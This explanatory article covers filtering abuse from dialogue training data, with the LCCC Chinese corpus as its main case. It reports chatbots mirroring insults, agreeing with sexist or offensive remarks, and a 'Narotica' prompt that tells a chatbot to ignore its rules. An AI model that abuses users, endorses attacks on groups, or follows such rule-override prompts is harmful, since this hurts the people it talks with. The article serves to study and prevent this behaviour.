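# Filtering toxic and abusive content from dialogue training data with rules and trained classifiers

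## Why conversation data contains abuse and what a filter does

Filtering toxic content from dialogue data means removing insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups from human conversations before training a conversational model on them. These models, which run chatbots and AI assistants, learn much of how they speak from collections of conversations called dialogue corpora, and the people in them are often rude. Developers commonly clean a corpus in two stages. Hand-written rules and word lists first remove the obvious cases with almost no computation. A classifier, which is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, then judges what remains. The Chinese corpus LCCC was cleaned this way.

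### Threads, subtitles and chat logs

Most dialogue corpora come from one of three sources, of which social media threads give the most text. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research tried to make a chatbot safer. Its 1.5 billion pretraining examples came from Reddit, a forum site where users comment under one another's posts. A thread records who answered whom, which is needed to train a conversational model, but the writers are mostly strangers using pseudonyms.

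Film and television subtitles are closer to spoken language. A subtitle file is a timed list of lines, usually without speakers' names or scene breaks, so the corpus builder has to assume that each line replies to the one before it. The abuse in subtitles is scripted, and a threat that suits a film villain can be unsuitable for a chatbot to learn.

Logs of people talking to AI assistants are the newest source. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free ChatGPT access to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

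To turn conversations into training data, a program cuts each one into dialogue pairs. A pair consists of a context, which is one message or a short history of messages, and the reply that follows it. In an invented thread, Mara posts a photograph with the words "First bookshelf I ever built." Jo replies, "Damn, that's gorgeous. What wood is it?" Pete, also replying to the photograph, writes, "My dog could build a straighter one." Mara tells Pete that the wall is crooked, not the shelf, and Pete answers, "Nobody asked you, idiot."

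These five messages make four pairs, because every message except the opening post is a reply. Jo's compliment and Pete's remark about the dog each form a pair with the opening post. Mara's answer has a context of two messages, and Pete's last line has a context of three. Xu and colleagues kept at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the context and 128 of the reply, so long histories were cut short.

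The thread is short but awkward to clean. Jo swears but is being nice. The remark about the dog is an insult that contains no offensive words. Mara replies civilly to a rude message, and deleting both messages would remove an example of someone handling rudeness well.

### Why the model repeats what it reads

Developers usually train a conversational model in two runs. They first pretrain it on general text or, for the chatbots of 2020, on Reddit threads. They then fine-tune it in a much smaller run on chosen examples. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations that paid crowdworkers had written to show particular skills, such as empathy or knowledge of a topic.

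Both runs can use the same objective, maximum likelihood. For a context *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the model to lower the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

This objective trains the model to give a higher probability to each token of the reply that a person actually wrote, given the context and the preceding tokens. The word "idiot" after "Nobody asked you" enters the sum in the same way as "pine" after a question about wood, because no term depends on whether the reply is kind. A model that fitted its corpus perfectly would therefore produce insults as often as they appear in the corpus, and in similar contexts.

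In a thread, an insult is the reply in one training pair and part of the context in the next, so the model also learns what people write after an insult, which is often another insult. Xu and colleagues note that their models frequently copy the input and tend to agree with the other speaker, which are both problems when that speaker is hostile. In the best-known failure, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which learned directly from its users, in less than a day because of racist and sexist tweets.

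Current assistants are trained further to avoid abusive language, but they can still produce it. *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that ChatGPT produced insults and swear words when researchers had it respond to tense human arguments. The result doesn't show how much of this came from the training data and how much from the hostile context, but it does show that the mirroring continued after the models of 2020.

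Swearing alone is weaker evidence of abuse. The AI testing firm Vals found that a few recent models swear in their working notes, which users don't see, when a task goes badly. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) reports that one of these models wrote the same four-letter word 316 times across 50 of 2,655 runs, with 241 of those uses in two runaway runs. The swearing wasn't aimed at anyone, and imitation is a plausible explanation, since people also swear at difficult tasks.

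### How much abuse the corpora contain

Xu and colleagues compared human replies in two corpora, Reddit and ConvAI2. Crowdworkers wrote ConvAI2 under instructions that forbade toxic language. The researchers took 2,000 conversation histories from each corpus and checked the human replies with a list of offensive words and a trained classifier. The word list flagged 8.8% of replies on Reddit and 0.3% on ConvAI2, while the classifier flagged 16.5% and 3.9%. The results are dated, since they cover Reddit only up to 2019 and rely on the detectors of that time.

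Neither detector measures the true rate of abuse. A word list that includes "damn" flags Jo's compliment and lets the remark about the dog through, and a classifier also flags some harmless text and misses some abuse. On ConvAI2 the classifier flagged thirteen times as many replies as the list did. The writers may have insulted each other politely, without using listed words, or the classifier may have flagged harmless text. Because ConvAI2 contains so little abuse, false positives could account for much of the 3.9%. The difference between the corpora is more reliable, since both detectors flagged a far higher share of Reddit.

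By the classifier's measure, a model pretrained only on Reddit was about as offensive as people on Reddit, though it used fewer of the words on the word list. When Xu and colleagues gave the model Reddit contexts, the classifier flagged 19.3% of its replies, slightly more than the 16.5% of human replies it flagged. The word list flagged only 4.9% of the model's replies, about half the rate for human replies.

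### Abuse aimed at chatbots

In assistant logs, unlike discussion threads, only one side is a person, and most of the insults come from that side. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation service, over every turn. At least one detector flagged 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns.

Those percentages are weaker evidence for the point than they seem. Of the user turns that Moderation flagged, 88.51% were sexual, and when a user asks for erotica and the chatbot writes it, both turns are flagged though neither insults anyone. Moderation also flagged chatbots more often than users in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M (4.12% against 3.08%) and in ShareGPT (0.28% against 0.16%). Even in WildChat, it flagged chatbots more often in April and May 2023, before an OpenAI update that June. For insults specifically, counts of what users type are better evidence.

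Such counts reached the news in November 2026, when outlets in several countries reported that a third of American chatbot users swear at or insult their chatbots. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) credits the figure to the company Searchable, which analysed 8 million messages. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) dates the messages to between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes Searchable as saying that 33% of American users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words they typed or said to the chatbots were derogatory.

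Estimates of the share of users who are abusive depend heavily on the method. Even surveys that ask people about their own behaviour vary widely. Nearly 70% admitted to swearing at chatbots in the survey behind TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, while in Talker Research's *48 of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* only 7% of 2,000 respondents described themselves as sometimes impolite. For someone cleaning a log, the rate per word is more useful than either figure. About one word in 520 is derogatory, so the great majority of what users type is harmless, and a filter has to find the rest without removing harmless text.

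Frustration explains much of the abuse. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of the hostile messages followed ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misread requests, and another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. So the pairs with abusive contexts probably include many in which the assistant had just failed. According to 24 Канал, 31% of complaints with swearing were resolved by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm ones.

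People were rude to chatbots well before the current assistants. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hill and colleagues that found almost thirty times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. Company policies may now reduce this abuse somewhat. Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models since 12 November 2026, but this rule came too late to affect Searchable's sample.

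Whether the user or the assistant wrote the abuse matters because developers who fine-tune on assistant logs usually train the model to predict only the assistant's replies. A user's insult is then part of the context, and the model learns to answer it. Deleting every exchange that contains such an insult would leave the model with no examples of how to answer hostile people.

### Rules, scores and the arithmetic of errors

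A filter keeps, deletes or edits each dialogue pair. A rule is a hand-written test for deciding which to do, such as a limit on length. The most common rule is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases whose presence triggers removal. A trained classifier gives each text an abuse score, typically between 0 and 1, and the filter deletes pairs that score above a threshold the developer picks.

Suppose a classifier gives "Nobody asked you, idiot" a score of 0.96, the remark about the dog 0.55 and Jo's compliment 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 removes both insults and keeps the compliment. Raising it to 0.7 also keeps the remark about the dog, while lowering it to 0.2 removes the compliment too. Thresholds vary widely in real projects. Zhao and colleagues set Detoxify's at 0.1 after initial experiments, so their counts include text that a higher threshold would not have flagged. Where speed matters,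 a developer can build a cascade, in which a fast filter passes only suspicious examples to a slower, more accurate one.

People judge a filter by reading a sample of pairs and comparing their verdicts with the filter's. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs.

| | Filter removed | Filter kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

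The base rate, the share of abusive pairs before filtering, is 10 in 100. Precision is the share of removed pairs that were abusive, 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of abusive pairs that the filter removed, 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.73 for this filter and drops sharply if either precision or recall is poor. The false omission rate is the share of kept pairs that are abusive, 2 of 88, or 2.3%, and it describes the data the model will be trained on. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a filter that removed nothing would still get 90 pairs right, compared with 94 for this filter.

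A filter's precision also depends on how common abuse is in the corpus. If this filter were applied to a cleaner collection of 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are abusive, and erred at the same rates, it would still find 80 of the 100. But it would also remove 4 in every 90 harmless pairs, which now means 440 of them, and its precision would fall from 67% to 15%. A developer who reads that a classifier is precise therefore needs to know the base rate of abuse in its test data.

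Recall is harder to measure because the toxic turns a filter misses are scattered through everything it keeps. A second detector can expose some of them. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and Moderation flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. If every flagged turn were toxic, recall would be at most 58% for Moderation and 78% for Detoxify, and lower if neither detector caught some toxic turns.

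These quantities also explain the order of the steps in a project. The developers first need a policy that defines abuse, because nobody can judge whether a removal is right or wrong without one. Rules come next because they take little effort to apply and reduce the amount of text people have to read. Annotators then label a sample of pairs under the policy, and the developers train the classifier on those labels and set its threshold. People then audit the filter by reading samples of the removed pairs to estimate precision and of the kept pairs to estimate the false omission rate. Finally, the developers train the conversational model on the cleaned corpus and test how it responds, including to people who are rude to it.

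## A complete pipeline: the Chinese corpus LCCC

LCCC, the Large-scale Cleaned Chinese Conversation corpus, comes mainly from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Its makers, most of them at Tsinghua University, wanted to pretrain a Chinese conversational model, which required far more dialogue than they could pay people to write. *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2020) describes how they crawled 79 million conversations and deleted more than nine in ten. They released a strictly filtered version, LCCC-base, with 6.8 million conversations, and a looser one, LCCC-large, with 12 million. They cleaned the data partly to remove insults, threats and obscenity, but they measured abuse only indirectly.

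### From news comments to conversations

Before filtering any text, Wang and colleagues picked a batch of Weibo accounts belonging to professional news organisations and gathered the users who commented there. They regarded these commenters as "high-quality" users because robot accounts seldom pay attention to the daily news. They then crawled these seed users' own posts and the comments underneath.

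Choosing users this way should keep out many bots and their advertising. It doesn't exclude rude people, and users who comment on the news may well be ruder than average. Anyone can also comment under a seed user's post.

Comments and replies form a tree with the post at its root. A program turned each tree into conversations with a depth-first search, which follows one chain of replies to its end, then goes back to the last fork and follows the next chain. Each path from the post to a final reply became one conversation. The bookshelf thread in the previous section would give two conversations. The first is Mara's post and Jo's compliment. The second is Mara's post, Pete's remark about the dog, Mara's answer, and the final reply, "Nobody asked you, idiot."

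Paths overlap, because a comment with ten separate replies appears in at least ten conversations. An insult that starts a long quarrel therefore appears many times in the raw data, and a filter that deletes whole conversations removes every path that contains it.

### Nine rules and five blocklists

Four of the nine rules edit a conversation but keep it. They delete platform tags such as "Reply to @" with a username, remove web addresses, split conversations of more than 30 turns, and cut a phrase that occurs more than six times in a sentence down to one copy. The other five delete the whole conversation if the reply is too long or too short, looks like an advertisement, matches a stock phrase such as "me too", or is identical to the post, or if 90% of its trigrams (runs of three words) are very common.

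None of the nine targets abuse, but the blocklists do, along with much else. They cover five kinds of content, shown here with the paper's examples in translation or paraphrase.

| Blocklist | Example |
|---|---|
| Dirty words, sensitive words and dialect | A complaint about the antics of a "little bitch" |
| Special topics | "You could try levofloxacin" (an antibiotic) |
| Names, forms of address and unknown abbreviations | A message telling a named person that they have no friends |
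| Special symbols and emoji | A face made of punctuation marks |
| Platform signs, such as words about ads, pictures and videos | A question about choosing a university, tagged "WeChat" |

Only part of the first list concerns abuse. The paper doesn't define "sensitive words", and dialect isn't abusive. The third example is a taunt, but the paper uses it as an example of a name. Without the name, it might have passed all five lists.

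汉语堂's *1200 万对话数据开放！清华 CoAI 课题组开源大规模对话数据和中文对话与训练模型* (2020), a repost of the group's Chinese announcement, adds that the team spent several weeks refining the rules by manual inspection.

The filter removes a whole conversation if it contains even one listed word. A list with "idiot" on it but not "damn" would keep Jo's compliment and delete the longer bookshelf conversation, including Mara's civil answer. The remark about the dog would be deleted only because a listed word came later on the same path, so it would have stayed in the corpus if Mara had ignored it.

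### Two classifiers for noise

Both classifiers in the second phase are versions of BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text and then adapted to a task with labelled examples. Wang and colleagues trained the first on 100,000 conversations that people had labelled as noisy or not. A conversation counted as noisy if it had any of the faults that the rules and blocklists target. It also counted if the topic would soon be out of date, or if the reply was clumsy, incomplete or irrelevant, or mentioned a festival, place, gender or time that the post hadn't.

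Some of this noise is ordinary conversation. In one of the paper's examples, someone posts that the holiday is nearly over, and another person replies that they want to go straight back to "the island city" once Spring Festival ends. This pair is noise because the post mentioned neither the festival nor the city. In another example, someone complains that there is nothing good on television and is told that a popular drama is about to reach its finale, which is noise because it will become outdated.

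Dirty words are one of thirteen kinds of noise that the paper illustrates, and the classifier learned a single label for all of them, so its score can't distinguish an insult from a typing error. A fluent, relevant insult has none of the faults that the annotators were asked to add to the list, so the classifier could learn to catch it only from examples labelled noisy for abusive language. Such examples would have been scarce if the annotators worked on conversations that had already passed the blocklists, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

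The second classifier was trained on 10,000 labelled utterances to find messages that make no sense without something outside the text. 汉语堂 gives pictures and videos as examples. Mara's "First bookshelf I ever built" accompanied a photograph, so this classifier might delete the entire thread, including the insults and the compliment, for a reason unrelated to Pete.

On test data, the first classifier was right 73.76% of the time and the second 77.60%. The team chose the final thresholds by comparing precision, recall and F-score at different settings, but did not publish those figures. They would measure how well the classifiers detected noise, and would not show how much abuse the classifiers caught.

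Accuracy can't supply the missing information, because very different filters can have the same accuracy. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test conversations are noisy. Both of these hypothetical classifiers label 738 correctly, which is close to the first classifier's published accuracy.

| | Noisy, removed | Noisy, kept | Clean, removed | Clean, kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 180 | 220 | 42 | 558 | 81% | 45% |
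| Eager | 340 | 60 | 202 | 398 | 63% | 85% |

Now suppose that 20 of the 400 noisy conversations are abusive. Either classifier could miss all 20 without changing a number in the table.

This happens with real detectors too. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *COLD*, tested several on Chinese social media posts, about 40% of them offensive. Baidu's commercial censorship service reached 63% accuracy but found only 22% of the offensive posts. A classifier trained on translated English comments reached only 60% accuracy but found 72% of them.

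### Nine conversations in ten deleted

Wang and colleagues give the number of conversations before and after cleaning, so readers can calculate the share kept. They call a post with one reply "single-turn" and longer exchanges "multi-turn".

| | Raw (millions) | Kept (millions) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCCC-base, single-turn | 52.71 | 3.35 | 6.4% |
| LCCC-base, multi-turn | 26.75 | 3.47 | 13.0% |
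| LCCC-base, total | 79.46 | 6.82 | 8.6% |
| LCCC-large, single-turn | 63.25 | 7.27 | 11.5% |
| LCCC-large, multi-turn | 28.19 | 4.73 | 16.8% |
| LCCC-large, total | 91.44 | 12.01 | 13.1% |

In LCCC-base, multi-turn conversations passed the filters twice as often as single-turn ones, even though a longer conversation has more chances to contain a listed word. One likely reason is that a lone comment under a post is more often an advertisement, a stock phrase or a remark about a picture, while people who reply to each other several times are usually having a real conversation.

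For LCCC-large, the team added film subtitles, forum threads, customer-service chats and other public corpora, and also relaxed the classifier threshold. The rise in the share of conversations kept, from 8.6% to 13.1%, combines the effects of both changes. The new sources added 1.44 million multi-turn conversations to the raw total, and the number kept rose by 1.27 million. Either the filters kept nearly all the multi-turn conversations from the new sources, or the looser threshold let in many more from Weibo.

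The paper doesn't break the deletions down by rule, list or classifier, but most can't have been for abuse. Deng and colleagues found that offensive posts were sparse on Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and attributed this to the platforms' own moderation. Even if a quarter of the raw conversations had contained abuse, more than two thirds of the deletions made to produce LCCC-base would have had another cause.

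Filtering lowers the share of abusive conversations only if it removes them at a higher rate than harmless ones. Deleting 91% of the conversations at random would leave that share about the same, so heavy deletion alone is not evidence that little abuse remains. Showing that the filters reduced the share requires checking the output for abuse.

### The comparison with STC

The paper's main evidence on toxicity is a comparison with STC, an older corpus of 4.4 million Weibo pairs. Wang and colleagues found items from their blocklists in 60% of STC's conversations. They also report that a model trained on STC produced five times as many blocklisted words as one trained on LCCC.

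The 60% is not a rate of abuse, because the lists also include emoji, names, medicines and words about pictures, any of which is enough for a match. The paper gives no separate count for dirty words. LCCC itself should score close to zero, because the team had already used the same lists to clean it, deleting every conversation with a listed word. An insult that isn't on the lists would go uncounted in both corpora.

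The comparison of the two models has the same weakness, but it shows that deleting listed words from the training data makes a model use them less. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the LCCC models had first trained on Chinese novels and write one character at a time, so they could still produce words that don't appear in LCCC. This may be why the LCCC model still produced a fifth as many listed words as the STC model. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so the gap could be between 5% and 1% of replies or between 0.5% and 0.1%.

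### The judges' ratings and a joke about a punch

Wang and colleagues also had three judges score 200 replies from each of five models. A reply scored 0 if it was ungrammatical, illogical or irrelevant, 1 if it was fluent and relevant, and 2 if it was also rich in content. The LCCC-large model averaged 1.22 and the LCCC-base model 1.15, compared with 1.08 for the best model without LCCC. Agreement among the judges was fair to moderate.

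The scale didn't measure safety. "Nobody asked you, idiot" would score at least 1 because it is fluent and relevant, and a more inventive insult could score 2. The ratings also don't isolate the effect of cleaning on quality, because the team never trained a model on the uncleaned Weibo conversations. The LCCC models may have done better because they were trained on millions more conversations.

In one sample from the paper, the post is about someone called Anthony whose hands are too small to get the ball in, and the model's reply means roughly "This kid is amazing, I really want to punch him." A safety judge would have had to decide whether this reply was safe. A Chinese reader would probably take it as joking admiration. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) uses "I want to punch women in the face" as an example of a sentence that is unsafe in any context. A blocklist containing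 the word "punch" would flag both sentences, although only the second attacks a group.

The model had trained on novels, then on LCCC-large, and finally on STC, the corpus in which 60% of conversations had matched the blocklists. The joke could have come from any of the three, so it would be wrong to blame the reply on a gap in LCCC's filters. All the models that the judges rated had also trained on STC, so the ratings reflect LCCC's influence only after final training on less carefully cleaned text.

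Under the heading "Toxic Generation Statistics", the project's code page, *CDial-GPT*, lists 23 cases of repetition, 9 dirty words and 2 other bad cases among 1,000 generated samples. The 0.9% rate for dirty words is low, but the page doesn't name the model or give a figure for one trained on unfiltered data. It also warns that some inappropriate content may remain in the corpus.

### Abuse that other researchers found

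In *SAFECONV*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) give a better idea of how much unsafe content remained. They trained a safety checker on English comments translated into Chinese and ran it on LCCC-base and on PchatbotW, another Weibo corpus, whose makers had filtered only for sensitive words. The checker flagged about 11.6% of conversations in LCCC-base and 17.7% in PchatbotW.

Most of those flags were false alarms. Annotators read 60,000 of the flagged LCCC-base conversations and labelled 7,520 replies (12.5%) as unsafe. If that share holds for everything the checker flagged, about 1.5% of LCCC-base conversations, or roughly 100,000, have an unsafe reply that the checker caught. The same calculation gives 3.4% for PchatbotW.

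These figures are rough. The real rates are higher to the extent that the checker missed unsafe replies. But the labeling was broad, which raises the measured rates: a reply counted as unsafe if just one of three annotators marked it so, and the definition covered self-deprecation and sensitive topics as well as insults. Part of the gap between the corpora comes from their content, because PchatbotW has more comments on news headlines and LCCC has more everyday chat. Still, the figures are evidence, independent of LCCC's own blocklists, that LCCC is cleaner than a similar corpus.

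Deng and colleagues gave the LCCC models posts about race, gender and region, and their detector classed 12.8% of the replies as offensive. The rate was about 20% after offensive posts and 5% after harmless ones. CPM, a general Chinese language model, gave offensive replies 32% of the time. Deng and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The dialogue data was strictly cleaned, and CPM's replies were more than twice as long, which left more room for offensive content.

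Stricter filtering made no clear difference to how often the models gave offensive replies. The detector flagged 12.8% of replies from each model, one trained on LCCC-base and the other on LCCC-large. When people judged 100 replies from each, they found 15 offensive replies from the base model and 20 from the large one, a gap that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues tested the models with 14,632 prompts chosen to provoke unsafe replies, and the base model gave 484 unsafe replies against the large one's 440. The two corpora also differ in size and sources, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the threshold. But the results are what one would expect if the threshold mostly controlled how much clumsy or irrelevant text got through.

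### What later projects took from LCCC

The same Tsinghua group (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2021, in *EVA*) used nearly the same nine rules and five categories of listed words to clean a much larger set of 1.4 billion Chinese dialogue pairs. They describe no classifier for noise. When Deng and colleagues tested the resulting model, it gave offensive replies 10.8% of the time, slightly less often than the LCCC models. Because EVA was far larger and wrote shorter replies, we can't tell from this comparison whether LCCC's classifiers helped reduce abuse, but nothing in it suggests that they did.

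For the next version, Gu, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *EVA2.0*, used LCCC both as training data and to clean other data. They trained a classifier on it to recognise whether a reply suits its context, and gave that score 80% of the weight in deciding which conversations to keep. The rest came from fluency and from words shared between context and reply. Only the rule-based stage, which drew on the code released with LCCC, filtered for abuse, using a list of illegal and vulgar words. The finished model still produced some socially prejudiced replies, including one that preferred male doctors, a preference that can be expressed without vulgar words.

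*OPD*, a 2023 model from the CoAI group, followed a similar plan. Filtering kept about 10% of the data, close to LCCC's rate, and three models scored replies for relevance, specificity and interest. In this line of work, trained classifiers came to be used for judging conversational quality, while word lists were still used to filter abuse.

Other researchers have used LCCC as a source of Chinese small talk. *A Chit-Chats Enhanced Task-Oriented Dialogue Corpora for Fuse-Motive Conversation Systems* (2022) mixes LCCC-base chat into conversations about practical tasks. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2023), a report on a competition to score chatbots automatically, includes LCCC among its Chinese sources. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) uses LCCC as its Chinese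 dialogue test. *Continuous Speech Tokens Makes LLMs Robust Multi-Modality Learners* (2024) turns LCCC-base into synthetic speech, with many voices for the questions and one for the answers.

Anyone who downloads the corpus today gets little help in judging how much abuse it contains. The *Dataset Card for LCCC* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face describes a rigorous cleaning process that removed offensive words, but its entries for annotators, personal information, biases and other known limitations are still blank.

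## Deciding what counts as abuse and how much to delete

LCCC's blocklists mixed abuse with other unwanted text. Developers can avoid this by writing a policy before they write any code. In the policy, they separate the kinds of content, decide how to handle each, and set how much text to delete when a message breaks the policy.

### Six kinds of content

Researchers have no common definition of abuse. Xu and colleagues list several earlier classification schemes, which differ even within the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. The organisers looked for profanity, sexual content, violence, racially inflammatory content and other hate speech. One competing team used six categories, including criticism, which the organisers didn't list.

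*Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses* (Zhang, Ren and de Rijke, 2020) uses a much broader scheme, with 17 categories of "malevolent" reply. Besides insults and threats, they include jealousy, indifference ("I'm not interested at all") and defiance of authority ("I hate school and the government"). Thirty chatbot users rated the categories, and their ratings suggest that any of the 17 would put them off continuing the conversation.

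This list describes what a chatbot shouldn't say, not what people may say to it. For example, Zhang, Ren and de Rijke reasonably count suicidal statements as unacceptable replies, but users in distress also write them, and a chatbot needs examples of how to answer. A policy therefore needs separate decisions for the reply and the context.

Here is one workable policy for a general-purpose chatbot. The example of an attack on a group comes from the 17-category scheme, and the other examples are invented.

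| Kind | Example | In the reply | In the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | "Damn, that's gorgeous." | Keep | Keep |
| Insult | "Nobody asked you, idiot." | Delete | Keep if the reply is civil |
| Threat | "I know which car is yours." | Delete | Keep if the reply is civil |
| Sexual content | An explicit story written on request | Delete, unless the product is for adults | Keep if the reply declines |
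| Attack on a group | "Women are not professional." | Delete, however polite | Keep if the reply doesn't agree |
| Sensitive topic | "Should the state fund religious schools?" | Keep | Keep |

Profanity and insults need separate categories because each often occurs without the other. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) checked offensive Reddit replies against a list of 378 bad words, phrases and patterns, and a third of the replies matched nothing on it. They also tested DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its Reddit training data. It still gave 179 offensive replies to 2,000 threads, and only 3.35% of those replies contained profanity.

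Sexual content needs its own row because it can be far more common than the other categories. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's Moderation service flagged 5.93% of WildChat turns as sexual, compared with 0.79% for violence, 0.70% for harassment and 0.14% for hate.

The policy also has to specify what share of people must object before a message counts as abusive. Xu and colleagues had judges estimate how many people would object to each of their base model's replies in 180 conversations where people had tried to provoke chatbots. The judges found 55.0% of the replies acceptable. They thought that fewer than one person in ten would object to another 18.3%, that a larger minority would object to 14.4%, and that most people would object to 12.2%. The share of replies counted as unsafe therefore ranges from 12% under a majority standard to 45% under the strictest standard.

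### Sensitive topics are a separate decision

People can discuss politics or religion without abusing anyone, so an abuse filter keeps most such discussions. Xu and colleagues paired crowdworkers and told them to talk about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, or sex and relationships. They divided the resulting 131 conversations into 1,811 examples, and their abuse classifier flagged 9.61% of the examples.

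That figure shows that the two categories overlap little. It doesn't measure recall for abuse, because nobody had labelled the examples as abusive and most of them probably weren't. A developer can therefore use an abuse filter without losing most political talk, but can't rely on it to make a chatbot avoid politics.

Recognising topics takes another classifier. Xu and colleagues trained one on Reddit threads, labelling each thread by the forum it appeared in. The classifier found 88.5% of the political examples but only 32.1% of those about sex and relationships, perhaps because conversations in Reddit's forums on sex differ from the crowdworkers' talk about dating.

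People may also like a chatbot less when it avoids sensitive topics. When the researchers made their chatbot change the subject whenever the topic classifier detected a sensitive topic, judges chose the original chatbot over the evasive one 63% of the time. This experiment tested a filter on live conversation, not the effect of deleting topics from training data, but it is still a reason to keep sensitive topics by default and delete them only for a stated purpose. For medical advice, the main danger is false information, which an abuse classifier can't detect.

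### Friendly swearing, quotations and fiction

Some messages will fit two rows of the table or none. The policy should include worked examples of these, because otherwise each annotator will invent a different rule.

Friendly swearing is easy to judge when it has no target, as in "Damn, that's gorgeous." It is harder when a friend writes "You magnificent bastard, you finished it!" This affectionate message is harmless as context, but as a reply it teaches a chatbot to call users bastards when they aren't its friends. A cautious policy keeps untargeted friendly profanity in both context and replies, and deletes friendly insults only from replies.

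Under the policy, annotators can by default keep messages that quote abuse to report or discuss it, such as "The referee says a fan called him a parasite." The exception is a quotation that the writer endorses, such as a slur followed by "He's right, you know."

Keeping quoted abuse is especially important when a victim is reporting it. "My boss called me a useless cow in front of everyone" contains an insult, but the person who wrote it may want help. Deleting the message and its reply removes an example of someone answering a distressed person, which a developer would want a chatbot to learn. The reply still needs its own check, because a reply such as "Well, are you?" is abusive.

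Replies that object to abuse often repeat it, as in "Don't call her an idiot." These replies are among the most useful examples in a corpus, and a blocklist that includes "idiot" deletes them. Some objections are themselves abusive, such as "Only an idiot would say that." A policy might keep the first example and delete the second, even though both writers are defending someone.

Fiction is the hardest case to settle with one rule. If a user asked for a thriller, the request in the context explains a villain's threat, so the pair can stay in the training data. Subtitle files usually have no such request, and a model trained on them gets no sign that the speaker is a villain. Developers can label the lines as film dialogue or apply the ordinary rules for replies.

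Exempting all fiction would go too far, because people use stories to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent 3,903 copies of a prompt called Narotica, which asks for an explicit interactive story and instructs the chatbot to ignore its rules.

Crude rules against fiction delete too much. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a model that imitates chatbot users. Its makers started from a version of WildChat that was already free of flagged conversations, then removed every conversation with a "toxic string". The strings included the names of four characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, which they added to exclude one prolific user. This also removed other users' conversations that mentioned a character such as Monika or Yuri, whatever else those conversations contained.

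### When agreement is abusive

"I agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather but abusive after a slur. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a person tells the researchers' base chatbot that women belong in the home, and it answers, "They sure do." A classifier could not detect that this reply is abusive without the previous message as input.

Baheti and colleagues measured how common such agreement is. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, half from forums of all kinds and half from forums known for toxic content. In each half they took 500 threads at random and 500 whose last comment a classifier had rated offensive. They then had DialoGPT and GPT-3, a much larger general model, each reply to every thread.

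Five crowdworkers read each thread. They marked whether each message was rude or disrespectful to a person or group, and whether each reply agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the earlier messages. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it. This low threshold suited the task because annotators often disagreed.

People agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments and 12.89% of safe ones. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. When the researchers ran their own classifiers over 5 million threads, they again found more agreement after offensive comments. People agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones.

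The gap between the human rates probably reflects who replies more than what readers think. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment tend to ignore it, so those who reply are mostly sympathisers. A model trained only on the replies therefore learns that agreement often follows an offensive comment.

A policy that checks each message alone would catch some of this agreement, because people who agree with abuse often add their own. Annotators labelled 90.7% of the agreeing human replies as offensive, but they could see the whole thread, so we can't tell from this figure how many replies would have looked offensive out of context.

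Checking replies alone may make agreement with offensive comments more common. Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on replies that their classifier rated safe, then tested it on 500 threads ending in an offensive comment. The share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they also required the training replies to be neutral in stance, agreement fell to 9.0%, and 18.2% of replies were offensive.

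These figures come from classifiers, and the stance classifier was weak, so the rise in agreement is uncertain. Human judges saw a similar pattern in Blender, a Facebook chatbot fine-tuned on polite conversations. On 250 offensive threads, Blender gave fewer offensive replies than DialoGPT (13.6% against 26.0%) but agreed more often (26.0% against 21.2%), frequently with openings such as "I know, right?"

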